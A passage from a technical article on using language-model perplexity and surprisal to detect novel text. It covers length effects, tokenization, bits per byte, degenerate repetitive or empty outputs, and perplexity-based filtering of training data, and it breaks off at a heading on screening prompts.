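About 15% of normal ten-token texts would exceed the threshold. Practically no normal 1,000-token text would, but the detector would also miss a 1,000-token text averaging 3.5 nats per token, even though that is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

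Averaging also hides brief oddities. Suppose a 2,000-token text contains 20 tokens with a surprisal of 10 nats each, where 3 nats is typical. Those tokens raise the text's average by 20 · (10 − 3) / 2,000 = 0.07 nats. The averages of normal texts of that length vary by about as much.

### Length-matched thresholds, standardized scores and windows

The simplest remedy for the first error is to compare each text with normal texts of similar length. One sorts the reference texts into length bands and sets each band's threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of its scores. This gives a false-positive rate of about 5% at every length without assuming independence. Each band needs enough texts, because with only 20 the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. This method also discards length as evidence. Requests to the overloaded web server were much longer than normal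 ones, but a detector that compares them only with normal requests of similar length can't use this difference without a separate test of length.

A standardized score replaces the bands with a formula:

z = (average surprisal − 3) / (3 / √n)

Calculating the standard deviation from text length with a formula needs less data, but it assumes that token scores are independent, which is false for real texts. Some authors and subjects are harder to predict throughout a text. Suppose these differences alone give the average scores of normal texts a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. The full standard deviation at 1,000 tokens is then √(0.4² + 9/1,000) = 0.41 nats, instead of the 0.09 that the formula gives. A normal text only one true standard deviation above the mean therefore gets z = 4.3, so the formula produces false alarms on long texts.

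Another version uses the model's own expectations. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point and Vₜ is the variance of the surprisal under that prediction, the score is

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ Vₜ)

For text sampled from the model, each difference sₜ − Hₜ averages zero whatever came before it. The differences are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, even though the tokens depend on one another. The score also accounts for places where almost any name could appear. But the zero average is guaranteed only for text sampled from the model. Human text can have a different average surprisal, so the threshold still has to be set from real examples.

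None of these scores can find a short odd passage, because they combine all the tokens. To find one, some perplexity filters average over every window of w consecutive tokens and keep the highest average. The next table compares window sizes on three texts of 2,000 tokens each. The first text has 20 odd tokens in one place, the second has one odd token in every 100, and the third has no odd passage but a mean of 3.5 nats throughout. Each entry is the number of standard deviations, for that window size, by which the average exceeds 3 nats.

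| Tokens averaged | 20 odd tokens together | 20 odd tokens spread out | Mean of 3.5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Window of 200 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Window of 20 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A window works best when it is as long as the odd passage, but that length isn't known in advance. Short windows are poor at detecting text that is slightly strange throughout, and no window helps when the odd tokens are scattered.

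Taking a maximum also brings back the length bias, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high window. Suppose 1% of normal 20-token windows exceed the threshold. A 2,000-token text contains 100 separate windows, so the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Flagging only 1% of normal texts of this length requires a threshold that only about one normal window in 10,000 exceeds. If window averages follow a bell curve, the threshold must rise from about 4.6 to 5.5 nats, which is still low enough to catch the passage at 10 nats. Real texts contain lists, quotations and foreign names, so their highest windows will often exceed what this calculation predicts. Setting the threshold from the maxima of real texts of similar length corrects for both the length bias and these higher windows.

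### One sentence under two tokenizers

Averages over tokens also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a sentence has nine ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 2 nats each and one rare word with a probability of 0.001. One tokenizer keeps the rare word whole, while another splits it into three pieces, which the model gives probabilities of 0.002, 0.5 and 1. The word's total surprisal is 6.9 nats either way, so the sentence's total stays at 24.9 nats. But the average falls from 24.9/10 = 2.49 nats per token with the first tokenizer to 24.9/12 = 2.08 with the second, and the perplexity falls from 12.1 to 8.0.

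This error can make unfamiliar text seem less novel than it is. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, and the later pieces of a rare word are often easy to predict from the first. Rare words therefore add easy tokens that lower the average. An unfamiliar script is an extreme case, because the tokenizer may have to split it into single bytes. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, warns that this can make a model's perplexity misleadingly low in a language it has never seen.

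One study compared 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same material. Their perplexity depended mainly on vocabulary size. A smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens, and perplexity fell as the number of tokens rose (rank correlation −0.93). A perplexity of 20 under one tokenizer and 30 under another therefore doesn't show that the second model predicts the text less well.

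### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. Bits per byte is the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes that a computer needs to store the text:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · log₂(perplexity)

If the sentence with the rare word is 50 bytes long, it scores 0.72 bits per byte under both tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte to compare models that read tokens with models that read single bytes. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), 8,192 bytes correspond to 1,732 tokens, or about 4.73 bytes per token. At that rate, a perplexity of 12 per token equals 0.76 bits per byte.

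Dividing surprisal by bytes biases comparisons between languages, as dividing by tokens does. A Latin letter usually takes one byte and a Khmer character typically takes three, so a Khmer sentence with the same total surprisal gets a lower score per byte. In the experiment with 50 models, the rank correlation between bits per byte and the number of bytes was −0.94. *Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing total surprisal over sentences with the same meaning. This total had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, characters or bytes. A novelty detector seldom has translations to compare, but the same principle applies to records that all contain the same fields. Each record already holds a fixed amount of content, so there is less reason to divide its total surprisal by its length.

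Even within one language, bits per byte depends on the tokenizer. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, the formula becomes

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the number of bits per token. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the product, in bits per byte, for English web text with one common type of tokenizer and found that it was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Between untrained models using two published tokenizers, it differed by 0.88 bits per byte, even though both tokenizers have 200,000 tokens.

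The same formula shows how a tokenizer can help detect novelty on its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this untrained model gives every text a perplexity of 50,000. But ordinary English, at 4.73 bytes per token, scores 3.3 bits per byte, while a text that splits into two-byte tokens scores 7.8. The second text scores higher because it contains letter combinations that were rare in the tokenizer's training data, a form of novelty that the model's perplexity does not reflect.

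Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third property. This matters when comparing models with different tokenizers, but a detector that uses a single model and tokenizer can still rank texts consistently.

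### All the tokenizations of a string

Total surprisal has a tokenization problem too, because a model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens and the same string can correspond to many sequences. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary that consists of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" then has four tokenizations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. The probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

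P(string) = sum of P(tokenization) over all tokenizations of the string

Suppose a word can be tokenized in four ways, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.0096, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The word's probability is their sum, 0.01, so its surprisal is 4.61 nats. In practice, software scores only the tokenizer's default choice, here the whole word as one token, and reports 4.65 nats. Leaving out the other tokenizations can only lower the probability, so the usual score makes every string look slightly more novel than it is under the model.

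Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the tokenizations of a long text one by one. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations with Llama 2's vocabulary. The sum would still be feasible if each token's probability depended only on the token before it, because one could move through the text from left to right and combine all the partial tokenizations that end with the same token. A large language model's prediction depends on every earlier token, so partial tokenizations cannot be combined this way.

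Geh and colleagues prove that computing a string's total probability across all its tokenizations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula with true-or-false variables. They represent each variable as a choice between ways of tokenizing part of a string, so that the number of solutions can be calculated from the string's total probability. A fast general method for computing that probability would therefore also count the solutions quickly, which no known method can do for all formulas. The proof covers exact computation in the worst case, so estimates may still be good enough.

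The standard way to estimate a string's probability is to sample its tokenizations. Chirkova and colleagues divide the text into blocks of roughly one word and have the language model score up to 128 tokenizations of the first block. They pick one at random in proportion to its probability, then do the same for the next block. At the end they divide the probability of the whole tokenization by the probability of having picked it. The average of this ratio over many samples, 30 in their experiments, is an unbiased estimate.

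### How much the default tokenization misses

Chirkova and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM and reported that the gap is at most 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases. In their table, this is true of 8 of the 16 model and dataset pairs. The gap was 0.10% for French and 1.31% for Basque under BLOOM, and 1.99% for transcribed White House speeches under GPT-2. On Wikipedia text, the default tokenization had a probability above 99.9% for about 90% of the blocks. The exceptions were words such as "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". The error is therefore largest for rare words, which a novelty score is supposed to detect.

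The earlier *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) found gaps of up to 1.9%, measured in perplexity rather than log-likelihood. Cao and Rimell trained a model on news, tested it on abstracts of scientific papers, and divided the total surprisal by the number of words to make different tokenizations comparable. Summing over sampled tokenizations lowered the perplexity per word from 179.20 to 175.87, which is a reduction of 0.019 nats per word, or 0.36% of the log-likelihood. This largest gap is therefore smaller than the limit that Chirkova and colleagues give for most cases.

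The tokenization error is also less than 1% of the difference a detector would use. The same model had a perplexity of 22.62 on unseen news and 179.20 on the scientific abstracts, so the abstracts were more surprising by log(179.20 / 22.62) = 2.07 nats per word.

Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, found that the default tokenization remains a reasonable approximation in the newer models Llama 2 and Gemma 3. They also found that a common sampling method underestimates the probability of the other tokenizations in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and data, so earlier estimates of the gap may be somewhat low. They could show this because their own method adds up the probabilities of distinct tokenizations, starting with those that split one default token in two, so its result can never exceed the true sum. They tested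 only open models because the comparison with sampling requires direct access to token probabilities.

In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much probability a model gives to token sequences that its tokenizer would never produce. Removing these sequences and rescaling the rest lowered the average surprisal of test strings under the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 161.5 to 160.1 bits. The correction subtracts the same 1.4 bits from every string, so their ranking by total surprisal doesn't change. It also implies that only about 2^(−1.4), or 38%, of the sequences the model generates are ones its tokenizer would produce.

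The approximation is therefore less reliable for text written by a model. Geh and colleagues give the example of the invented word "Hypnopaturist", for which the default tokenization has only 0.04% of the word's probability under the model. Storing the generated text and tokenizing it again adds about 7.8 nats to this word's surprisal, which raises the average over a 20-token text by 0.39 nats per token. Keeping the tokens the model produced avoids the problem.

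Small gaps also depend on training the model with a fixed vocabulary and one tokenization of each text. *ZIP2ZIP++* (Geng, Gentilini and colleagues, 2026) studied models that build new tokens from repeated passages as they read, so the same text can be divided in many plausible ways. For one version of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5, counting all valid divisions of each new token lowered the perplexity per word on Wikipedia text from 16.8 to 14.8, a 4.5% change in log-likelihood that is far larger than the gaps in most ordinary models.

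When the two models in a likelihood ratio have different tokenizers, their token probabilities are not directly comparable, so *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) recommends comparing the probabilities of byte strings. For a whole text, each model's total log-probability under its own default tokenization is usually close enough to its byte-string log-probability. Finding which passage causes a high ratio, however, requires scores for the same positions in both models. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes how to approximate these scores. The method keeps a limited number of likely partial tokenizations, adds up the probability that each gives to the next byte, and discards those that no longer fit the text or have become too improbable.

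### Choosing the unit of novelty

Better thresholds and estimates can correct many of these effects. Setting thresholds from reference texts of similar length accounts for the greater variation in short texts' average scores and for the higher maximum scores that long texts tend to have because they contain more tokens. Scoring only the default tokenization leaves out the probability of the text's other tokenizations, but that probability is usually too small to matter, and sampling can estimate it when it isn't.

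Whether to score a whole document or its strangest passage depends on what the user is looking for, and more data would not settle it. Of two texts in the table of windows, one has a run of 20 strange tokens and the other is slightly unusual throughout. The average over all 2,000 tokens, which measures how unusual the document is, ranks the second text as far more novel. A 20-token window, which measures how unusual the strangest passage is, reverses the order. An archivist looking for documents from a different source would want the average, while an editor looking for an inserted paragraph would want the window. Using both requires a stricter threshold for each to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

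The choice between tokens and bytes also changes what the score means. Perplexity amounts to a comparison with random tokens, and bits per byte to a comparison with random bytes, because for a text of B bytes

(1/B) · log₂ [256^(−B) / q(x)] = bits per byte − 8

No normalization formula can supply a more realistic alternative than these. Scoring an agent's action record also requires deciding whose tokens to count.

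## Why repetitive and empty text scores as likely

Language models give high probability to some texts that hardly anyone would write, such as a story that repeats one sentence twenty times or a translation with no words. Researchers call such output degenerate. It is a problem whether surprisal is summed or averaged, because empty text tends to get a low total and repetitive text a low average.

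### Three findings from 2019

Researchers noticed the problem when they looked for the most probable text a model could produce. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They collected 5,000 passages for each method and scored them with the same model. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

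| Continuation | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A one-sided novelty detector would therefore rank the loops as far more ordinary than the human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found the same pattern in a model they trained. With greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

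Beam search can miss the most probable text, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds it. Each added token lowers a translation's log-probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search that kept ten partial translations at a time never returned an empty one, but only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With three other translation models, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of the sentences.

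### A missing ending and a repeated sentence

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of search on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a short story. MAP decoding is the search for the most probable output. In one story, Sarah's father buys her a telescope, and she goes out every night to look at the sky. The token counts below include the end-of-text marker.

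| Ending | Tokens | Log-probability (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −7.79 | 2,416 |
| "Sarah never looked back." | 6 | −7.97 | 3.8 |
| "Sarah loved her new telescope." (the original ending) | 7 | −8.59 | 3.4 |

The model gives the empty ending a probability of only 0.04%, but that is about twice the probability of the original sentence. Nearly all the remaining probability is spread over other endings, each less probable than the empty one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the ranking if the software scores the end marker. Without the marker, an empty text has no tokens to score, so its perplexity is undefined.

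Averaging has the opposite effect on loops. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a surprisal of 4 nats per token when it first appears and 0.05 nats per token in every later copy. For m copies,

average surprisal = (40 + 0.5 · (m − 1)) / (10 · m)

| Copies | Total surprisal (nats) | Average per token (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 4.00 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 2.03 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 42.0 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
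| 20 | 49.5 | 0.25 | 1.28 |

The 19 repeats add only 9.5 nats in total, so an odd sentence repeated this way would also have a low perplexity. Ten tokens of gibberish at 10 nats each, followed by the same repeats, would have a perplexity of 1.73.

In real models, surprisal falls gradually as text repeats. Holtzman and colleagues found that nearly every phrase they tested, including randomly sampled ones, became more probable with each repetition. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this effect in eleven recent open models by feeding them up to 200 copies of a sentence. After 200 copies, the median log-odds of the next token in the loop were above 6.5 in ten of the models. Log-odds of 6.5 correspond to a probability of 99.85%, or a surprisal of 0.0015 nats, so 0.05 nats is a conservative estimate for a long loop.

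### How a correct model can have a degenerate peak

The 2019 results could mean that the models estimate the probabilities of text poorly, or that the most probable text is unlike most text drawn from the distribution. The second is true of the biased coin, whose most probable sequence lies outside the typical set.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue for the second reading. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models for three language pairs, in both directions. Depending on the model, the empty translation appeared in the samples for only 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, and in those cases it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search output differed more and was usually too short. An empty translation can be the most probable one because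 the remaining probability is spread over so many alternatives. For up to 37% of the sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

Yoshida and colleagues turn this into an argument about perfect models. Suppose there are N good outputs, all equally likely, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of M bad outputs. A model that learns this data perfectly gives each bad output a higher probability than any good one if

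ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 possible translations and there are 10 possible bad outputs, a third of the training examples would have to be bad for each bad output to be as likely as each translation. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, only 8 in 10³⁰ examples would have to be bad. The arithmetic is similar to the earlier example, where a tiny model error made novel items more probable than normal ones, but here the error is in the data and the model reproduces it correctly.

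If this argument is right, the empty output should be the most probable one more often when many answers are acceptable. Yoshida and colleagues found this in LLaMA, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The empty response was the most probable one for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions asked for a fact with a single correct answer. They also searched for the most probable text of a fixed length. All 30 of the randomly chosen story endings they found this way were grammatical and fit the story, so very probable text isn't always degenerate. However, they searched only up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a repetitive loop.

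A correct model can also become more confident as a loop continues. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small network on random walks through a graph. At a junction, an ordinary walk returned to the start with probability 0.3. When one training example in 1,000 only went back and forth between the start and the junction, the network's probability of returning rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

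A perfect model of this data would do the same. An ordinary walk completes one such round trip with probability 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, and a looping example always completes it. After k round trips,

P(looping example) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.21^k)

This is 10% after three round trips, 71% after five and over 99.9% after ten. Similarly, someone who has read the same sentence ten times in a row would be right to expect it again, since the text is probably a song lyric, lines written as a school punishment or the output of faulty software.

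Holtzman and colleagues suggest a different reason why human text is not the most probable text. People avoid stating the obvious, so they keep choosing less predictable words, and a model that predicts one word at a time has trouble capturing this. But the gap can arise without any avoidance of the obvious, since a biased coin also typically produces sequences less probable than its most probable one. The trouble capturing people's word choices is an error in the model's predictions, because the chain rule is exact and a perfect next-token model would reproduce those choices.

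### Evidence of model error

The models do have errors. For example, Yoshida and colleagues say that the story model's stories are much cleaner than typical translation data, and they attribute its empty endings to fine-tuning that did not fully erase what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end. Two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on complete responses gave the empty response the highest probability for 16% and 7.7% of instructions, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data would justify this.

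The sampling evidence is also weaker than it looks. By Eikema and Aziz's figures, the models produce roughly one empty translation in every 3,000 to 12,000 samples. That rate is low, but it may still be far higher than the rate in the training data, and a comparison of averages could not detect such a small excess.

Models can also err in the other direction. If GPT-2 were a perfect model, its samples would have about the same perplexity as human text, but its samples have a perplexity of 22.73 and human text has 12.38, a difference of 0.61 nats per token. The model evidently gives too much probability to unlikely tokens overall. However, its samples loop no more often than human text does (0.22% against 0.28%), so there is no evidence here that it overestimates the probability of loops. These counts are small, at about a dozen loops in 5,000 passages.

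Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective, which maximizes the likelihood of human text. They point out that their model's most probable next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next token had done so only 49% of the time. A perfect model could show the same gap, just as the most probable next flip of the biased coin is always heads even though only 60% of actual flips are.

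Their experiment is more informative. They added a penalty for every earlier token c that would be wrong as the next one:

penalty = −log(1 − P(c))

They also fine-tuned the model to lower the probability of repeated n-grams in its own output. Repetition fell substantially, while perplexity on human text stayed about the same. Two models can therefore predict human text equally well but assign very different probabilities to loops. This result doesn't show why the original model favored repetition, however, because the penalty would also reduce repetition in a model that had correctly estimated how often people repeat themselves.

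Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, provide better evidence that looping can result from model error. Pipis and colleagues gave several of them problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if one 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose responses it had learned from, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap suggests that this student learned it imperfectly.

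The graph task shows how such an error can arise. Suppose five paths leave the junction and only one leads to the goal. The training walks take the correct path with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A network that can't work out which path is correct divides the 0.7 among all five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding keeps going back.

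A much smaller error can have a similar effect. In another version, the training walks choose among the five paths at random. The network learned nearly equal probabilities but gave slightly higher ones to the same paths on each visit, and with greedy decoding it tried its most probable path almost 12 times per walk on average. Sampling from the learned probabilities produced walks almost exactly as long as the training walks (29.56 steps against 29.92). Loops in greedy output are therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities are badly wrong.

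### Repetitive training data and copying circuits

Researchers who accept that the models make errors still disagree about what causes them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, contrasts an explanation based on training data with one based on the trained network. The main evidence for the first is an experiment by Li et al. (2023), who trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive data led to more repetitive output, and blocking the model's attention to repeated words during training reduced the effect. In the second explanation, the errors come from copying circuits, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. Both explanations could be true, since repetitive data could shape the circuits.

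Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. He started each one from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the model's most probable next token, given only the last two. He then counted how often the sequence ended in a single token repeating forever. Among small models trained on the same text collection, this happened in 43.2% of runs for Pythia, 5.2% for GPT-Neo and none for two models with other designs. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo held across a wide range of model sizes. The larger GPT-Neo models usually reached the same token as Pythia, a line break, but then produced other tokens instead of repeating it forever.

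These results show that the text collection and the model's size do not determine this kind of repetition. The models also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules, so the results don't show that the circuits determine it. The test is also far from ordinary use. When the models had 16 tokens of context instead of two, four of the six never settled on a repeating token. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data.

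Even within one model, loops may have more than one cause. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, collected sentence openings after which a Pythia model fell into a loop. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt that contained only the looping text, twice. The model produced the same tokens from both prompts. Its confidence in the loop was high from the first cycle after the natural opening, but started much lower and rose steeply after the copied text. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, supported the loop in both cases, and others in only one. The natural openings had been selected for leading to loops, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that identical repeated text can have quite different surprisal in its first few cycles, depending on what came before.

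### Consequences for a novelty score

A detector would face the same problem with long loops under any of these explanations. If a better model raised the surprisal of the repeats tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 nats per token, the text with 20 copies would have a perplexity of 1.96, still far below the 12.38 of human text. A one-sided threshold that flags only high perplexity would miss the text at either surprisal, but a two-sided threshold would easily catch it.

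Opposite deviations can still cancel in a two-sided test, as with the 60 heads followed by 40 tails. For example, a text with 200 unlikely tokens at 5 nats each, followed by a 200-token loop at 0.05 nats per token, has a perplexity of 12.5, almost the same as human text.

A likelihood ratio helps less here than it did with the coin, because a language model adapts to what it has just read. The biased coin's probabilities never change, so a model of a repeating coin can assign the sequence a much higher likelihood. In the example, an alternative model that predicted every repeat with certainty would gain only 9.5 nats over 190 tokens. Scoring each sentence without the preceding text works better. The 20 copies then have a total surprisal of 800 nats instead of 49.5, and the difference shows how much the text repeats itself.

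How to handle empty text depends on why the model scores it as likely. If blank answers occur in the reference data at the rate the model predicts, a blank answer is normal and its low total surprisal is correct. Cleaning the data and retraining would make blanks look novel, which is the right result if they were included by mistake. If the model gives blanks a high probability that the data doesn't support, cleaning the data won't help, and the detector needs a separate check for empty text or a better model. If the cause lies in the network's design or training, a threshold chosen for one family of models may fail for another, even if both were trained on the same data.

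### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One could check a model's probabilities against counts in a large collection of unseen text. In the example with 20 copies, the repeats add 9.5 nats of surprisal, so the model predicts that about one in 13,000 such sentences will be followed by 19 more copies. One could also find passages in which a sentence has already occurred two, three or ten times in a row, and compare how often another copy follows with the model's prediction. Close agreement would mean that the low surprisal of loops reflects how often text actually repeats. The same comparison works for empty outputs, and it avoids greedy decoding, which can turn a tiny error into an endless loop.

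Researchers would need to control the training data to find the source of any disagreement. They could generate text from a known source without blanks or loops, add either at rates such as zero, one in a million and one in a thousand, and train several kinds of network with the same tokenizer and the same order of examples. If the training data is responsible, the probability each network gives to blanks or loops should track the added rate and fall to zero when none are added. A probability that stays well above zero after training on clean data would suggest a learning error, while differences between the networks would suggest that their design is responsible. Pipis and colleagues ran part of this experiment by adding loops at a single rate to the training data of one kind of network.

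## How well perplexity filters work

Developers already use perplexity to choose training data for language models and to screen the prompts sent to them, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on it. These three uses provide practical tests of the four views. They differ in what counts as a normal text and in whether high or low perplexity is suspicious.

| Use | What counts as normal | What the filter removes or flags |
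|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text like a trusted source, or like most of the dataset | High perplexity, low perplexity or both |
| Prompts | Readable text | High perplexity |
| Machine-written text | Human writing | Low perplexity |

### Ranking training data

Web crawls contain so much junk that developers need an automatic way to rank pages. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. They scored each web page with the model for its language, so a page counted as normal if it resembled Wikipedia. They then divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity.

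News articles and other well-written pages mostly fell into the low-perplexity group. Word representations trained on that group scored 77.9 on English analogy tests, compared with 74.2 for the middle group and 62.0 for the high-perplexity group. But the high-perplexity group also contained good text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, so Wenzek and colleagues didn't discard any text because of its score. *CCMatrix* (2019), a project to find translated sentences on the web, kept only the low-perplexity pages.

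When the reference model was trained on general web text or on the dataset itself, low perplexity instead marks text that is typical of the data, and a new model may learn little from more of it. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared keeping the lowest, middle and highest parts of the perplexity range. Keeping the middle half worked best, lowering perplexity on unseen web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything. Keeping the lowest part worked poorly. Repetitive loops are unlikely to be the main reason, because other filters had already removed repetitive documents.

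In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on a random part of a dataset and used it to rank the rest. They then trained larger models on half of the ranked text. The scores below are average accuracies on question-answering tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

| Dataset and model size | Half kept | Average, unfiltered | Average, filtered | Symbolic problems, unfiltered | Symbolic problems, filtered |
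|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | Highest perplexity | 13.73 | 15.62 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Pile, 3 billion | Highest perplexity | 18.63 | 20.67 | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 | 15.35 | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 | 19.79 | 4.40 | 3.30 |

Ankner and colleagues tried several rules and found that removing both the most and the least probable text worked best for Dolma, while removing only probable text, the opposite of what *CCMatrix* did, worked best for the Pile. They warn that the best rule for one dataset can do harm on another. The difference may arise because web scrapes make up 81% of Dolma but only 16% of the Pile, so improbable text in the Pile is probably more often specialist writing than junk.

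### Counting tokens instead

Developers can also filter without a reference model. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, count how often each token occurs in the dataset, which gives its frequency p(token). For each document they compute

μ = average of log p(token)

σ = standard deviation of p(token)

and discard documents for which either number is far from the median. A page of line breaks has an unusually high μ, and a page in a foreign script has an unusually low one. A list of nouns without grammar tends to have an unusual σ.

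They compared this filter with a perplexity filter that removes the text with the lowest and highest perplexity. Each filter kept half of a sample of Dolma, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the text each filter kept.

| Filter | Average score | Symbolic problems | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | None |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

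Shuffling the words of a document changes neither μ nor σ, so the token-frequency filter can't tell whether one word follows sensibly from another. Its success suggests that much of the benefit of perplexity filtering comes from removing crude junk, which can be recognized without a sequence model. However, only about half of the documents in the most extreme 10% by perplexity were also in the most extreme 10% by μ, so the two filters don't simply find the same documents.

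Both studies found that perplexity filtering hurt performance on symbolic problems. Seo and colleagues suggest that filters remove small but useful amounts of code and mathematics, which look unusual next to ordinary prose.

Seo and colleagues also mixed Chinese encyclopedia pages into the English data. When the Chinese text was only 1% as large as the English text, the token-frequency filter treated nearly all of it as outliers. When it was more than 20% as large, the filter treated only about 10% of it as outliers, the same as random selection would. The Chinese pages were of the same quality in both cases, so their apparent novelty depended on the rest of the dataset.

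### Improbable text can be useful

The third view, that only a comparison of models is informative, has some support from data selection. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured how well 90 public models predict text from tens of thousands of websites. They selected the sites where the models that predicted the text better also tended to score higher on benchmarks. A specialist site can qualify even if its text has high perplexity under every model, because only the ranking of the models matters. In tests with models of 160 million parameters, this method outperformed one based on short word sequences on all eight benchmarks and matched the best hand-built classifier. The method predicts how useful text is for training, however, rather than how novel it is.

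The benefit of filtering also depends on how long the model is trained. When Ankner and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter models five times as long, the gain from filtering fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points on Dolma but hardly changed on the Pile.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions of it. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, however, models of at least 330 million parameters predicted unseen text better if they had learned from the unfiltered sample. They even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. A shuffled document should have a very high perplexity, but it still shows which words tend to occur together.

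None of the five filters used perplexity, so this is only indirect evidence about perplexity filters, but it does show that improbable text can be useful. Filtering still helps when computation is limited. Mohri and colleagues project that a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform a filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs.

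### Screening prompts

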